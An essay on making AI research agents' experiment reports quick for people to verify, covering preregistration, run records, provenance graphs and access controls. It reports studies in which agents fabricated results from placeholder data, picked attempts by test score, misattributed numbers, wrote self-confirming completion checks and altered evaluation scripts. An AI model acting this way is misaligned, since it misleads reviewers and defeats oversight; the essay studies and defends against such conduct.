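# Designing AI-written experiment reports so that people can check them quickly

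## What a reviewer has to establish, and why ordinary reports make it slow

A research agent is an AI system that plans experiments, writes and runs the code for them, and reports the results. It consists of a language model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, executes its commands and can record them independently of what the model writes. Machine learning suits research agents well because its experiments are programs and their results are files. An agent can turn a short request into a finished paper, with tables and figures, without further human input.

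AI systems can write research papers quickly and cheaply. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun et al., 2026), a survey of the field up to June 2026, reports that The AI Scientist wrote papers for roughly $15 each and that FARS produced 100 papers in 228 hours. Somebody still has to decide whether to believe the results. That reviewer may be a journal referee or the colleague who asked for the experiment and now has to act on it. Verification time is the human time needed to reach a justified verdict on one claim or a whole report. The way an agent builds its report can shorten or lengthen that time considerably, even when the underlying experiments are the same.

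A run is one execution of an experiment with a particular code version, configuration (settings such as how long to train), data and seed. The seed is a number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the order in which the model sees its training examples. Runs that differ only in their seed give somewhat different scores, so researchers repeat an experiment over several seeds and report the average. The spread between seeds shows how large a difference chance alone can produce. During a run, the program records what it did and measured in a file called a log. The run record consists of the log, commands, code version, configuration, data, outputs and times. Provenance is the recorded chain from a number in the report back to the run, code and data that produced it.

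### An invented example

The following case is invented. An agent has the task of improving a machine-learning method. It tries 12 variants and reports the best, variant B, with the result "74.6% against 71.2%, averaged over five seeds", where 71.2% is the accuracy of the unmodified method, the baseline. The agent's result files contain these values:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Seed 5 | Mean |
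|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 71.0 | 71.6 | 70.8 | 71.9 | 70.7 | 71.2 |
| Variant B | 73.1 | 71.8 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 72.1 | 72.8 |

The agent reported 74.6 as B's mean, but that is the score of B's best seed. The real mean is 72.8, so the improvement is 1.6 points, not 3.4, and B's worst seed scores below the baseline's best. The agent did the runs and 74.6 is in its files, but it attached that value to the wrong quantity, so the number is misattributed rather than invented.

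### Five questions

To accept the sentence about B, a reviewer needs a yes to each of five questions.

1. Did the run happen? The sentence presupposes ten finished runs, five of the baseline and five of B, all on the full dataset. A log with start and end times can settle this, and more convincingly if the harness wrote it.
2. Does each number belong to the result that the report attaches it to? Here the example fails.
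3. Does the code do what the text describes? Suppose the agent describes B as a single change to the method. The code may contain a second change, such as longer training for B than for the baseline, or the described change may sit in a function that the final program never calls.
4. Did the agent choose the analysis before it saw the results? It tried 12 variants. If it picked B by comparing the same scores that it then reports, part of B's lead may be luck, and that would remain true if every number in the report were correct.
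5. Does the conclusion follow? A lead of 1.6 points over five seeds is some evidence for B on the dataset in question. It is much weaker evidence that B is the better method in general. No file answers this question. It takes judgement, and a reviewer who has spent the afternoon on the other four has little left for it.

### Why a fluent report is slow to check

An agent can write "averaged over five seeds" whether it averaged five seeds, four or none. When a person wrote the methods section, fluent detail was at least weak evidence that the person had done the work, because making it up took some effort. A language model can produce that detail with no extra effort, so the reviewer needs evidence beyond the prose to answer each of the five questions.

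*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of a careful reader's work is finding out which evidence supports which sentence, and that reading is the smaller part. The paper gives no timings, but the invented example supports its argument. A reviewer who wants to check 74.6 has to find the result files, work out which folder belongs to B and which of several scores is the relevant one, and then compute the average. A text search for 74.6 finds a match in B's own results, which could lead a hurried reviewer to mark the figure as checked when it hasn't been. Standard provenance formats do not remove this work either. As Rasheed and colleagues point out, a record in W3C PROV, a common standard for noting which activity produced which file, shows what a system ran but not which evidence supports which claim.

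A paper alone may not show a reader how an experiment was actually run. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on an artificial classification task. They secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, which limits a legitimate score to about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported a test accuracy of 100% in three of twenty runs. The researchers investigated the suspicious runs and found that the system had often cut down the dataset or made a new one, and the finished papers sometimes left this out.

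A second experiment in the same work bears on whether the agent chose its analysis in advance. Both systems have an internal scoring step that picks which of several attempts to take further. Luo and colleagues gave that step five finished attempts, then reversed the test scores so that the attempt with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 never picked that attempt before the reversal, but picked it in 49% of 200 trials afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. A system that selects this way is using the test set to choose the winner, when it should be used only for the final measurement, and the resulting paper may show no sign of this.

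The researchers then used an AI auditor, built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check projects for four flaws. For each flaw, it checked 200 projects, half of them flawed, so guessing would have been right half the time. The auditor was right in 51% of cases when it had only the paper, and in 74% when it also had the logs and code. For selection by test score, the share of flawed projects it caught rose from 32% to 67%.

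These figures need some care because the researchers planted some of the flaws themselves and edited the logs to match, so in those cases the evidence was there to find. The auditor was a 2025 model, not a person, and even with all the materials it wrongly flagged 30% of the clean projects. Still, these limits don't easily explain why it did only about as well as chance when it had the paper alone.

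Reviewers can find an answer if they have the logs and code, but it may take them a lot of effort. Review is worth doing only if checking the work takes less effort than redoing it. Redoing the comparison in the example would require ten training runs, while checking B's mean only requires averaging five numbers, provided they are easy to find. If they are scattered among the unlabelled outputs of 12 variants, finding them can take more effort than doing a new set of runs.

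Reviewers who cannot spare the time or effort to check a result usually continue the project with it unchecked. In *Managing Verification Debt*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) use the term "verification debt" for the checking that remains to be done before anyone can rely on a claim, method or result. A result that carries this debt may still be correct. The debt begins when somebody bases a later claim or decision on the unchecked result. Delay alone does not create it, because an unchecked idea does no harm while everybody treats it as provisional.

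Suppose the team adopts variant B as its new baseline and records its mean as 74.6, when its true mean is 72.8. The next agent finds a variant with a true mean of 73.5. The team discards it because it looks worse than B, although it is better. By then the mistake is also harder to find, because the wrong number comes from an earlier project.

Celik and Al-Hashimi ask that before each consequential decision, an accountable person either clear the debt on which the decision rests or explicitly accept it. They do not ask for everything to be checked, because that would bring research to a halt. They also warn against judging the burden by length, since a brief answer can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate. Their paper is a commentary and has no data on how much debt research groups carry, but its definition is useful for deciding which checks can wait.

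### How agent-written papers fail

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) provides early evidence about which of the five questions agents' reports fail. It collected 201 open-ended research tasks from machine-learning workshops and had a coding agent, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run experiments for ten of them. In eight of the ten, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data. Later papers cite this as 80%, but it comes from only ten tasks and one agent. The execution traces showed that this tended to happen when the agent hit a runtime error or a missing software package and couldn't get the experiment working. It then generated plausible numbers, even when explicitly told not to fabricate.

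The ten human experts who reviewed the papers in that study mostly read the text, and they caught results that looked implausible, such as a random-sampling baseline of 0.65 where chance would give about 0.5. A reader can't spot a fabricated number from the text alone if it looks reasonable. The AI judge, which also had the code and logs, caught more cases.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test, a benchmark of 15 problems in fields from quantum computing to materials science. The problems came from ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories. Each problem was an unpublished follow-up to one of the contributor's own papers. Nine agents attempted all 15, producing 135 submissions, each with a paper, code and logs. The agents had no time limit, and the harness could relaunch them up to five times to review and improve their work.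 An AI judge graded each submission four times against a rubric specific to its problem.

The rubric has three gates. Work passes the integrity gate if it is free of fabrication and unverifiable claims, the completeness gate if it includes all the required material, and the sufficiency gate if it meets the standard the scientist set. The task description stated all the conditions in advance, so agents knew, for example, that numbers in the paper had to trace to an entry in the logs.

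Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed the integrity gate: 11 from GPT-6 Astra, 6 from GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 from Claude Opus 5.5. The other six agents had no passes. One submission, from GPT-6 Astra, was also complete. None met the scientist's standard, so none passed all three gates.

Some of this severity comes from failing any submission that misses a single criterion. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the integrity criteria, the pass rates of the three successful agents rose to 87%, 60% and 60%. The other six agents stayed at zero, so strict grading does not explain their results. The judge is a weaker part of the study. It ran on GPT-6 Astra, which was also the best-scoring contestant, and a judge built on another company's model passed more submissions in a sample that both graded.

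A reviewer learns more from the kinds of failure than from their number. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, counted the released verdicts by criterion. Of the 2,376 integrity criteria, roughly 18 per submission, 469 failed. For each type of criterion, the table gives the failure rate and the most directly relevant review question.

| Type of criterion | Share that failed | Review question |
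|---|---|---|
| Code and paper agree | 52% | Does the code do what the text describes? |
| Numbers trace to recorded outputs | 38% | Does each number belong to its result? |
| Disclosure of what the agent held fixed | 32% | Does the code do what the text describes? |
| Adherence to the method stated beforehand | 27% | Did the agent choose the analysis in advance? |
| Claims about what the agent executed | 26% | Did the run happen? |
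| Honest treatment of baselines | 8% | Does the conclusion follow? |
| Selective reporting | 5% | Did the agent choose the analysis in advance? |
| Hard-coded values in place of computed ones | 1% | Did the run happen? |
| Use of external code | 1% | Does the code do what the text describes? |

The failures are usually small mismatches between the write-up and the work. Overt misconduct, such as typing a result into the code and presenting it as computed, hardly appears. One paper reports 400 training epochs (passes through the training data) when the logs show 320. Another reports ten seeds when the agent ran nine. A third describes a model term that the final simulation never applies. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that the typical failure is misattribution rather than invention. In a sample of numbers they labelled by hand, about four in five of the unsupported ones were real values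 from the wrong place. One pattern they list is reporting a single seed's result as the average over seeds, which is what happened with variant B.

Lee and colleagues judge the same submissions more harshly. They count 90 with a mismatch between paper and code, 85 with numbers that contradict the evidence and 68 with false claims of completed work, and they call the failing submissions dishonest. The disagreement is partly about wording, because "false claims of completed work" covers both a report of ten seeds when the agent ran nine and a report of an experiment that never took place. A reviewer should want to know which of the two happened, but in either case has to start by comparing the text with the record.

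The 5% rate for selective reporting is less reliable than the other rates. A judge can only fail an agent for discarding attempts if those attempts left a trace, and many submissions lacked the records that would show one. Luo and colleagues' experiments on selection by test score used older systems, but they give a reason to expect more selective reporting than the judge recorded.

Reviewers can't substitute an agent's own assurances for a check. Lee and colleagues read the full working history of 64 submissions and found lenient self-verification in 58, meaning that the agent took a limited check as proof of something broader or accepted a result despite contrary evidence. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a completion checker that took its list of expected runs from the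 same script, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned runs were missing. A reader who saw "41/41" in the report would have had no reason to doubt it, and could have found the gap only by comparing the runs with the original plan.

Agents differ widely. GPT-6 Astra never failed the criteria on whether code and paper agree, while the six agents that had no integrity passes failed them between 56% and 84% of the time. Better models may well make some of these errors rare, but that alone will not make a report quick to check, because a reviewer who does not yet know whether a report is sound has to do the same tracing whether or not it contains errors.

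Checking a report can take much less time than producing it when the material is in order. The 135 submissions took about 1,943 machine hours to generate, roughly 31 times the 63 machine hours needed to grade them. The judge had a list of specific questions for each problem and the agent's working files to answer them from, which few human reviewers have. Even so, 128 of the 135 submissions had inadequate files or records. The missing items included a plan time-stamped before the evaluation, training logs for each seed, and a record of attempted work. For variant B, the seed logs would show that the reported mean is false, and a record of attempts would show the other 11 variants.

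## Fixing the analysis before the agent sees results

Even with its mean corrected, variant B in the invented example leads the baseline by 1.6 points. That lead is also suspect, because the agent picked B as the best of 12 variants, and the highest of 12 scores is likely to have been raised by chance.

B's five scores have a standard deviation of 1.12 points, so their average has a standard error of 0.50 points (1.12 / √5). The standard error measures how far a five-seed average typically lies from the average over unlimited seeds. Suppose that all 12 variants were really no better than the baseline and that each had B's standard error. The highest of 12 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant would still look about 0.8 points better than the baseline by chance (1.63 × 0.50), which is half of B's lead. With 100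 variants, the best would look about 1.25 points better.

A reviewer shouldn't simply subtract 0.8 from 1.6, because the calculation assumes that all the variants are equally good. If B really is much better than the other 11, luck had less to do with its selection. The reviewer can't tell whether it is from the scores used to pick B, but can test this with new runs of B and the baseline on seeds and data that weren't part of the selection.

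Preregistration means committing to a hypothesis, data, metric and analysis in a time-stamped plan before seeing the results. The agent can still try any number of variants, provided the report labels that search as exploratory and uses the word "confirmed" only for the test specified in the plan.

Preregistration comes from clinical trials, and psychology adopted it after many published findings failed to replicate. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, describes how the Open Science Collaboration repeated a set of psychology studies in 2015. Of the originals, 97% had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did, with effects about half as large. Some journals now offer registered reports, in which referees judge the plan and the journal accepts the study before anyone has results. Vaccaro cites three comparisons, including one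 by Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) of registered reports with the standard psychology literature, as early evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of preregistration, because the same pattern would appear whether preregistration curbs selection or researchers tend to preregister their riskier hypotheses.

### Evidence that agents select results

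The strongest evidence of selection by agents is the experiment described earlier, in which Luo and colleagues reversed the test scores and both systems' choices followed the reversed scores. To study choices that agents make before they have any results, the same researchers asked each system to pick four of 20 datasets of varying difficulty. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of 945 runs, whatever the order. The AI Scientist v2 seemed more strategic. When the prompt included the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five tiers, compared with 18% when the prompt left those scores out.

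The results for metrics were similar. The task description offered two equally valid metrics. With one ordering, Agent Laboratory reported only the first in all 20 runs, but it usually reported both when the order was reversed. The AI Scientist v2 used neither in 16 of 40 runs and substituted measures such as training loss. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system was choosing the metric that made its results look better. Much of this is therefore arbitrary, but an arbitrary choice can still favour the agent's method, and a reader of the finished paper can't tell whether a favourable choice was arbitrary or deliberate.

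Agents also misjudge which results are improvements. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined the records of existing agent runs, including eight attempts to speed up the training of a small language model. Of the results that agents read as improvements, only 16% beat the best result so far in that run, but later experiments built on 91%. On a set of hardware-design tasks, agents' verdicts were only weakly related to whether a result was an improvement. There, 29% of the results they read as improvements were real improvements, and so were 20% of the results they read as no improvement.

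Picking the best-looking intermediate result may not help, even when the agent does it properly. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, tested this on 576 runs with a preregistered plan. Choosing the saved version with the best development score, which the agent can see, changed the hidden score by −0.0008 compared with keeping the last version, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The version with the best hidden score was 0.028 ahead of the last one, but nobody could have picked it without looking at the hidden scores, and on one of the two tasks about half of its advantage was grading noise.

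In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers gave agents different personas and had them analyse the same data to answer the same question. The agents often reached opposite conclusions, in line with their personas' beliefs. On an immigration dataset that 42 human teams had already analysed, the agents reproduced 72% of the ideological gap between the human estimates. Very little of this was visible in the reports, 86% of which passed an AI review of their methods and 78% of which passed review by a majority of independent human experts. Because the researchers assigned the personas, the study shows how easily agents can be steered towards a conclusion, but it is weaker evidence of how often they become biased without such instructions.

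Some evidence suggests that agents don't always select favourable results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference submissions. Seven of 11 people surveyed thought the agent would cherry-pick results or p-hack (try analyses until one is statistically significant). After reading the agents' code and raw model calls, the researchers concluded that the agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. R&D World reported that one of the human reviewers nevertheless wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". Two case studies can't establish how common such selection is, but they do show that an agent can be suspected of it even when it has behaved well. A reliably dated plan would have given that reviewer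 something to check the suspicion against.

### What the plan has to fix

Vaccaro's paper treats AI agents as the subjects of experiments, for instance in studies of how language models negotiate. Here the agent is the researcher. The paper's taxonomy of free choices is still useful, because most of them have a counterpart in an agent's own experiments. It has seven groups:

- the choice of model, its settings and its computing budget
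- the tools, memory and software environment around the model
- the wording and order of prompts
- the tasks, the test items and the number of samples
- the handling of malformed or missing outputs
- the outcome measure, the statistical test and the removal of outliers
- the decision about which of all this to report

Vaccaro's example of an unequal budget is giving some conditions more room to "think". The equivalent in a training experiment is training the new method for longer than the baseline, or tuning it more carefully.

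To show how far these choices can move a result, Vaccaro tested whether seeing an irrelevant number pulls language models' estimates towards it, an effect known as anchoring. Combining nine models with different prompts, questions and rules for outliers gave 2,430 defensible versions of the experiment. Some showed a stronger effect than is typical in people, some showed none, and some showed the reverse.

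A plan for the variant B project could have looked like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The variant with the best validation score is more accurate than the baseline |
| Data split | Validation data for choosing among the variants; test data for the final comparison only |
| Primary metric | Mean test accuracy over seeds |
| Seeds | Five per variant for the choice; 14 new seeds each for the chosen variant and the baseline in the final test |
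| Equal conditions | Same training length and same tuning effort for every method |
| Exclusions | Drop a run only if it crashes; rerun it once with the same seed and report the crash |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 12 variants; add no variants or seeds once the test data are open |
| Success | The 95% confidence interval for the gain lies above zero |
| Failure | Any other outcome; the report gives the result and makes no claim of improvement |

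The number of seeds needed depends on the smallest gain worth finding. With the spread in the example, five seeds per method would detect a true gain of one point only about a third of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 14 seeds per method, though this estimate is rough because the spread comes from only five scores. The customary three seeds may therefore be too few to answer the agent's question. Real comparisons can need more than 14. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which repeatedly ran the same coding agents on the same task, found that detecting one model upgrade took about 21 runs of each version, and telling the agents apart on a single model took between 39 and 113.

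Fixing the metric achieves little if the agent can still decide after the fact that a poor run was "unstable", or add seeds until the average looks good. The exclusion and stopping-rule fields prevent this. The failure field keeps the agent from deciding for itself whether an ambiguous result counts as an "improvement". *Open-Endedness Bench* suggests that leaving that decision to the agent would be unwise.

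In some experiments, researchers can't fix everything at the start. Vaccaro's template allows staged plans that set the rules for later decisions in advance. For example, if accuracy in the pilot falls below 20%, the researcher lengthens the context by 500 tokens, and if it exceeds 90%, switches to harder items from a reserve set. An agent can follow rules like these without asking a person.

A single plan still covers only one of many defensible analyses. Where the conclusion might depend on that choice, the plan can list a set of models, prompts or settings and specify how the report will combine their results. The report then has to include every result from the set. If the plan listed three models, a robustness check over those three is good evidence. The same check is rather poor evidence if the agent tried six models and reported only the three that worked.

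### Showing that the plan came first

The agent can draft the plan, but it shouldn't be able to change the stored copy. Before the evaluation begins, the harness should send the plan to a public registry or to a team repository where the agent has no write access. The harness should also compute and store the plan's hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if even one character does. A reviewer can recompute the hash from the plan attached to the report, and if it matches the stored one, the two plans are the same.

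A hash doesn't contain a date, so the registry or repository has to record when it received the plan. The agent's own dates aren't reliable, because an agent with ordinary access to its machine can set the modification date of a file or the date on a commit in Git, the usual tool for tracking versions of code. The reviewer should compare the time of receipt with the start of the first evaluation run in the harness's log.

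Even a genuine time stamp shows only that the plan existed by a certain time, not that the agent had no results by then. Researchers using Vaccaro's template attest that data collection has not begun, and they risk their reputations if that is false. An agent has no comparable reputation to lose, so the harness's log is better evidence than the agent's attestation.

It also helps if the person who asked for the experiment reads the plan when the agent files it, because a badly chosen metric is much easier to fix before the runs than after them.

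### The deviation table

A deviation is any difference between the plan and what the agent did. Deviations are normal, and Vaccaro accepts them when the researcher discloses and justifies them, because sticking rigidly to a plan can mean reporting an analysis now known to be inferior. They become a problem when the report doesn't mention them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that deviations from the stated method were common in the verdicts they counted.

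Suppose the agent had filed the plan above and then picked B by its test scores, as it did in the example. The report would open with this table.

| Plan item | Planned | Done | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variants tried | 12 | 12 | None |
| Choice of variant | Best mean on validation data | Best mean on test data | Part of B's lead may be luck |
| Final test | 14 new seeds per method | The five seeds used for the choice | Nothing independent supports the lead |

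A reviewer can read this table in well under a minute and see that the next step is to treat B as a promising candidate and ask for the final test. Without the table, the reviewer would have to go through the outputs of 12 variants to work out which scores the agent had compared, and when. If the number of variants in the table matches the plan, the reviewer also doesn't need to reconstruct that number.

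The harness should fill in as much of the table as it can, taking the planned values from the stored plan and the actual values from the run record. The agent should explain each deviation but not decide what counts as one, because it may overlook the same things when filling in the table as it did when running the experiment. Claude Fable 5's completion checker, described earlier, missed four planned runs this way.

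Some choices never appear in the plan because nobody thought of them. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) partly addresses this by using a language model to extract decision points from agents' code and prose and map the options, without a predefined list of categories. In its case study, the code and the prose differed measurably. A similar tool could add a row to the table for each choice in the code that the plan left open, though reviewers would have to allow for the language model missing some.

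The table would not reveal the misattributed 74.6. The plan specified a mean and the report presents 74.6 as a mean, so the two appear to match.

### Ways around a plan

An agent can try 50 variants, find one that works, and only then register a plan to test that one, presenting the result as a prediction. Vaccaro proposes requiring a history of the pilot work, including how many prompts and models the researcher tried and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. People can lie about this history or forget parts of it, but an agent's harness can supply it from its own log, provided the log includes abandoned runs. The harness can also withhold the test data until it receives the plan. The agent can then explore the other data freely without contaminating the confirmatory test, unless the test data have leaked some other way.

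An easier way to cheat is to file many plans and report only the one that succeeds. If an agent files 20 plans for useless methods, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. Public registries have some defences against this. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) notes that the registry AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate submissions, and that the Open Science Framework makes plans public after an embargo. Inside an organisation, the harness can number every plan, and the report can list all the plans filed for the project with their outcomes, so that the reviewer can take the failures into account when judging a success.

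Vagueness is harder to police. "We will evaluate the method on standard benchmarks using appropriate metrics" is a plan that no result could violate. In Thomas and colleagues' template, the rule for which models qualify must be precise enough for a third party to apply without asking the researcher. The same standard suits every field in the template. The safest way to meet it is to include the analysis script in the plan, hash the two together and run the script on made-up scores before the experiment starts. A reviewer who suspects that a plan is vague can try to think of two analyses that satisfy it but could give different answers. If that is easy, the agent should rewrite the plan before it gets the data.

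Horton, Filippas and Manning have questioned whether preregistration is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro answers that low cost makes it more necessary, because expense used to limit how many versions a researcher could try. I think Vaccaro has the stronger argument. Other people can easily rerun a cheap experiment, but rerunning the published version doesn't reveal which other versions the agent tried.

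### Testing on the next model released

Preregistration protects a study best when the data don't exist yet, as when a psychologist hasn't tested any participants. It offers less protection when an agent uses a language model to label its data, because the agent can run the model at any time and adjust the prompt until the labels support the hypothesis.

Thomas and colleagues propose to restore the barrier by testing on a model that has not been released yet. The researcher uses current models to settle the procedure, registers it with a rule for which future models qualify, and then runs the confirmatory test on the first qualifying model to be released.

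They tried this on two tasks in which any positive finding had to be false. The first was to detect AI-written text among 100 peer reviews from 2020, before capable chatbots were widely available. The second was to judge which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, using 100 pairs in which the later day was no more likely than the earlier one to have fewer calories. They ran 11 combinations of prompt and settings on models from four companies. They counted a combination as manipulated if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the later day at least 53% of the time.

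In the first task, 17 of 23 manipulated results failed to carry over to the next model, as did 32 of 44 in the second. Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own study on 25 March 2026 and waited for the next model, which turned out to be Grok 4.20. Six of the seven configurations that had produced a false result on the previous model did not produce one on Grok 4.20.

Committing to a configuration before the model exists protects against false results. Using a newer model would not have been enough on its own, because four of the six models released after the registration still had at least one configuration that produced a false result. A researcher who waited for those models and then searched could have found such a configuration.

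The 53% threshold makes these results less impressive than they look, because a model guessing at random on 100 pairs would reach it about three times in ten. Many of the 44 were therefore probably flukes that would have vanished on any repeat. The study is good evidence that the protocol filters out lucky results, but weaker evidence that it would stop a prompt built to bias every model in the same direction, and some configurations did carry over.

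The method's drawbacks are modest. Someone registering on a random day in the period studied would have waited a median of about ten days for the next model. When the researchers added real effects of known size to the diary data, the next model confirmed them about as often as a repeat with the same model did. Ten days is still a long time for an agent that can finish an experiment overnight, so the method suits the few findings a team plans to rely on.

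Variant B would benefit from test data that didn't exist when the agent developed the method. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, the coding agents' gains shrank by two thirds on data from a later year than the one they had tuned on. If no new data are coming, the closest substitute is a test set that the harness keeps hidden from the agent and uses only once. Waiting for a new language model wouldn't help, because variant B doesn't depend on a model's labels.

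## Recording the run so that its history can be read

The "Done" column of a deviation table depends on a record of the run. For variant B, the harness has to record how many variants the agent tried, which scores it compared and when. It has to do this during the run, because agents overwrite files, delete failed attempts and reuse folder names.

### What a run record contains

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), a coding agent chose and carried out five studies without research advice from people. The agent had to keep append-only records, adding new entries without changing old ones. They covered its plans, a timeline, every message from outside, every paid model call with its cost, the computing environment and a hash of each file. These records describe the whole project. Each run also needs its own record, and the fields below cover what a reviewer of variant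 B would look for.

| Field | Review question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Run identifier, start and end times, exit status | Did the run happen? |
| Data files with hashes, split and number of examples | Did the run happen, and on the full dataset? |
| Seed | Does each number belong to its result? |
| Score for each seed, with metric, split and version of the evaluation script | Does each number belong to its result? |
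| Command, code version and software environment | Does the code do what the text describes? |
| Full configuration | Does the code do what the text describes? |
| Identifier of the plan, and position in the sequence of runs | Did the agent choose the analysis in advance? |
| Instructions from people during the project | Did the agent choose the analysis in advance? |

No field settles whether the conclusion follows, though the separate scores give the reviewer the spread needed to judge it.

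Some of these fields are easy to get slightly wrong. Agents often edit a script and run it without committing the change to Git, so the harness should store the files as they were at launch. It should also store the configuration after the program has filled in its default values. If the launch command doesn't mention training length, only the filled-in configuration can show that B trained for longer than the baseline. Readers could use the number of examples to spot a cut-down dataset of the kind Luo and colleagues found.

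The harness should create the record when a run starts and complete it when the run ends. If it writes the record only on success, crashed runs leave no record and the reviewer can't count the attempts.

One of Fujimura's five studies shows how such records can help a reviewer. The agent had planned control tests with shuffled data, and these produced changes as large as the real data did. The agent still presented the effect in its draft abstract, ignoring a rule it had written before seeing the results. An AI reviewer that had the dated plan caught this, and the agent changed its main result to "not established".

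### The history of one number

The provenance standard W3C PROV describes a history with three classes of object. An entity is a piece of data, such as a dataset, a script or a score. An activity is a process, such as a training run, that uses or generates entities. An agent is whoever or whatever is responsible for an activity. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) explains that this can be a person or software, so the harness is also an agent in PROV's terms. If somebody edits the evaluation script, the edited version is a new entity, and the graph shows which version produced each score.

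The table gives the graph behind the sentence about variant B, with one activity per row. The first two activities happened once for each of the five seeds, and the table shows them only for seed 3.

| Activity | Entities used | Entity generated | Responsible agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train B with seed 3 | Code, configuration, training data | Trained model B-3 | Research agent |
| Evaluate B-3 | Trained model B-3, test data, evaluation script | Score of 74.6 | Harness |
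| Average B's scores | 73.1, 71.8, 74.6, 72.4, 72.1 | Mean of 72.8 | Harness |
| Write the report | Score of 74.6 | "74.6% … averaged over five seeds" | Research agent |

A reviewer reads the graph backwards from the sentence. The path from 74.6 leads to a single evaluation and a single training run, bypassing the averaging step. If the sentence were correct, the path would lead through the mean to five training runs.

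The last row is the hardest to record. The harness can log that the agent opened the file of scores and the file with the mean, but when the agent types a number into its draft, the log doesn't show which file the number came from. For this reason, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, separates use from dependence. Software can log that a step used a file, but somebody usually has to infer whether the result depended on that file. They can test the inference by repeating the step without the file.

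Even with the last row filled in, a PROV graph wouldn't mark the sentence as wrong. Wang and colleagues add two relations that PROV lacks, support and contradiction. These compare the content of two items, whereas PROV records how each item was produced. The graph can show that 74.6 came from seed 3, but a reader or a checking program still has to detect that a single seed can't support a claim about an average.

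### Logs, events and the agent's own account

The raw harness log records every command, output, error message and model call. It is the closest thing to a full account of the run, but few people will read it from start to finish.

Structured events are easier to search. Each one uses fixed fields to record a single occurrence, such as the start of a run, a new score or the decision to drop a variant. The harness can record starts and scores by itself, but the agent or another model has to supply reasons, such as "dropped because training was unstable". These reasons are interpretations, so every event should list its author.

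The agent's own summary is the easiest record of a run to read and the least reliable. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) gives a prompt that has the agent end a session by listing the tasks it finished, the decisions it made and why, and the files it created or changed. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), the agent writes an entry before each run with its motivation, the exact change and the budget, then adds the result afterwards. Writing the entry first is useful because it records what the agent was trying to find out before it knew the answer.

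Wang and colleagues rank records by origin in much the same way. They trust records the software emits most, what a person or model infers later less, and what the agent says about itself least. The last group includes the agent's stated reasoning. A model can cite a passage it never used, or act on a stored note without mentioning it.

An agent's own record of a run can be wrong. When a conversation grows too long for a language model to process, the software replaces the older part with a summary, a step known as compaction. In three of the five runs in Fujimura's study, the agent mistook a message it had already answered for a new one after compaction, and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. Fujimura therefore took all times from records kept outside the research agent's session. The extra few minutes made no difference to the studies, but an agent could also miscount its seeds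 or variants after compaction, which would matter more and leave a record that looked just as tidy.

### Scores that the agent can read but not change

The scores need more protection than any other record, because the agent's task is usually to raise them. *RSI-Master* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026) labelled every experiment that five agent systems submitted on a benchmark where agents improve a language model by further training. Changes to the evaluation were the most common violation, ahead of data of doubtful origin and access to the test set. All five systems ran on the same model, Kimi K3.

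*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a way to prevent this. The agent submits a program, which runs in isolation with no network access and can return only output of a fixed format and limited size. A separate process that the agent can't reach loads a frozen copy of the evaluation script and computes the metric. The program therefore can't set its own score by printing a line such as "accuracy: 99%".

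The same principle applies to the other records. *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (2026) uses an access matrix, a table of what each participant may do to each part of a project. An access matrix for the variant B project could look like this.

| | Research agent | Harness | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code for the variants | Overwrite | Read, and copy at each launch | Read |
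| Plan, once filed | Read | Append | Read |
| Evaluation script | Read | Read | Read |
| Test data | None | Read | Read |
| Scores and raw log | Read | Append | Read |
| Agent's notes | Append | Read | Read |

File permissions or a separate machine should enforce the matrix. Fujimura instructed the agent not to read the folders of earlier studies, but nothing in the system would have stopped it from doing so.

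Du and colleagues tested a controlled environment of this sort, which limits agents to defined operations and stores every experiment permanently. The share of submissions containing a violation fell from 32.9% to 10.5% for Codex and from 8.2% to 4.7% for Claude Code. Their own full system had no recorded violations, but that result calls for some caution because they wrote the categories and applied the labels themselves. The Codex and Claude Code results show that restricting an agent's actions doesn't eliminate violations.

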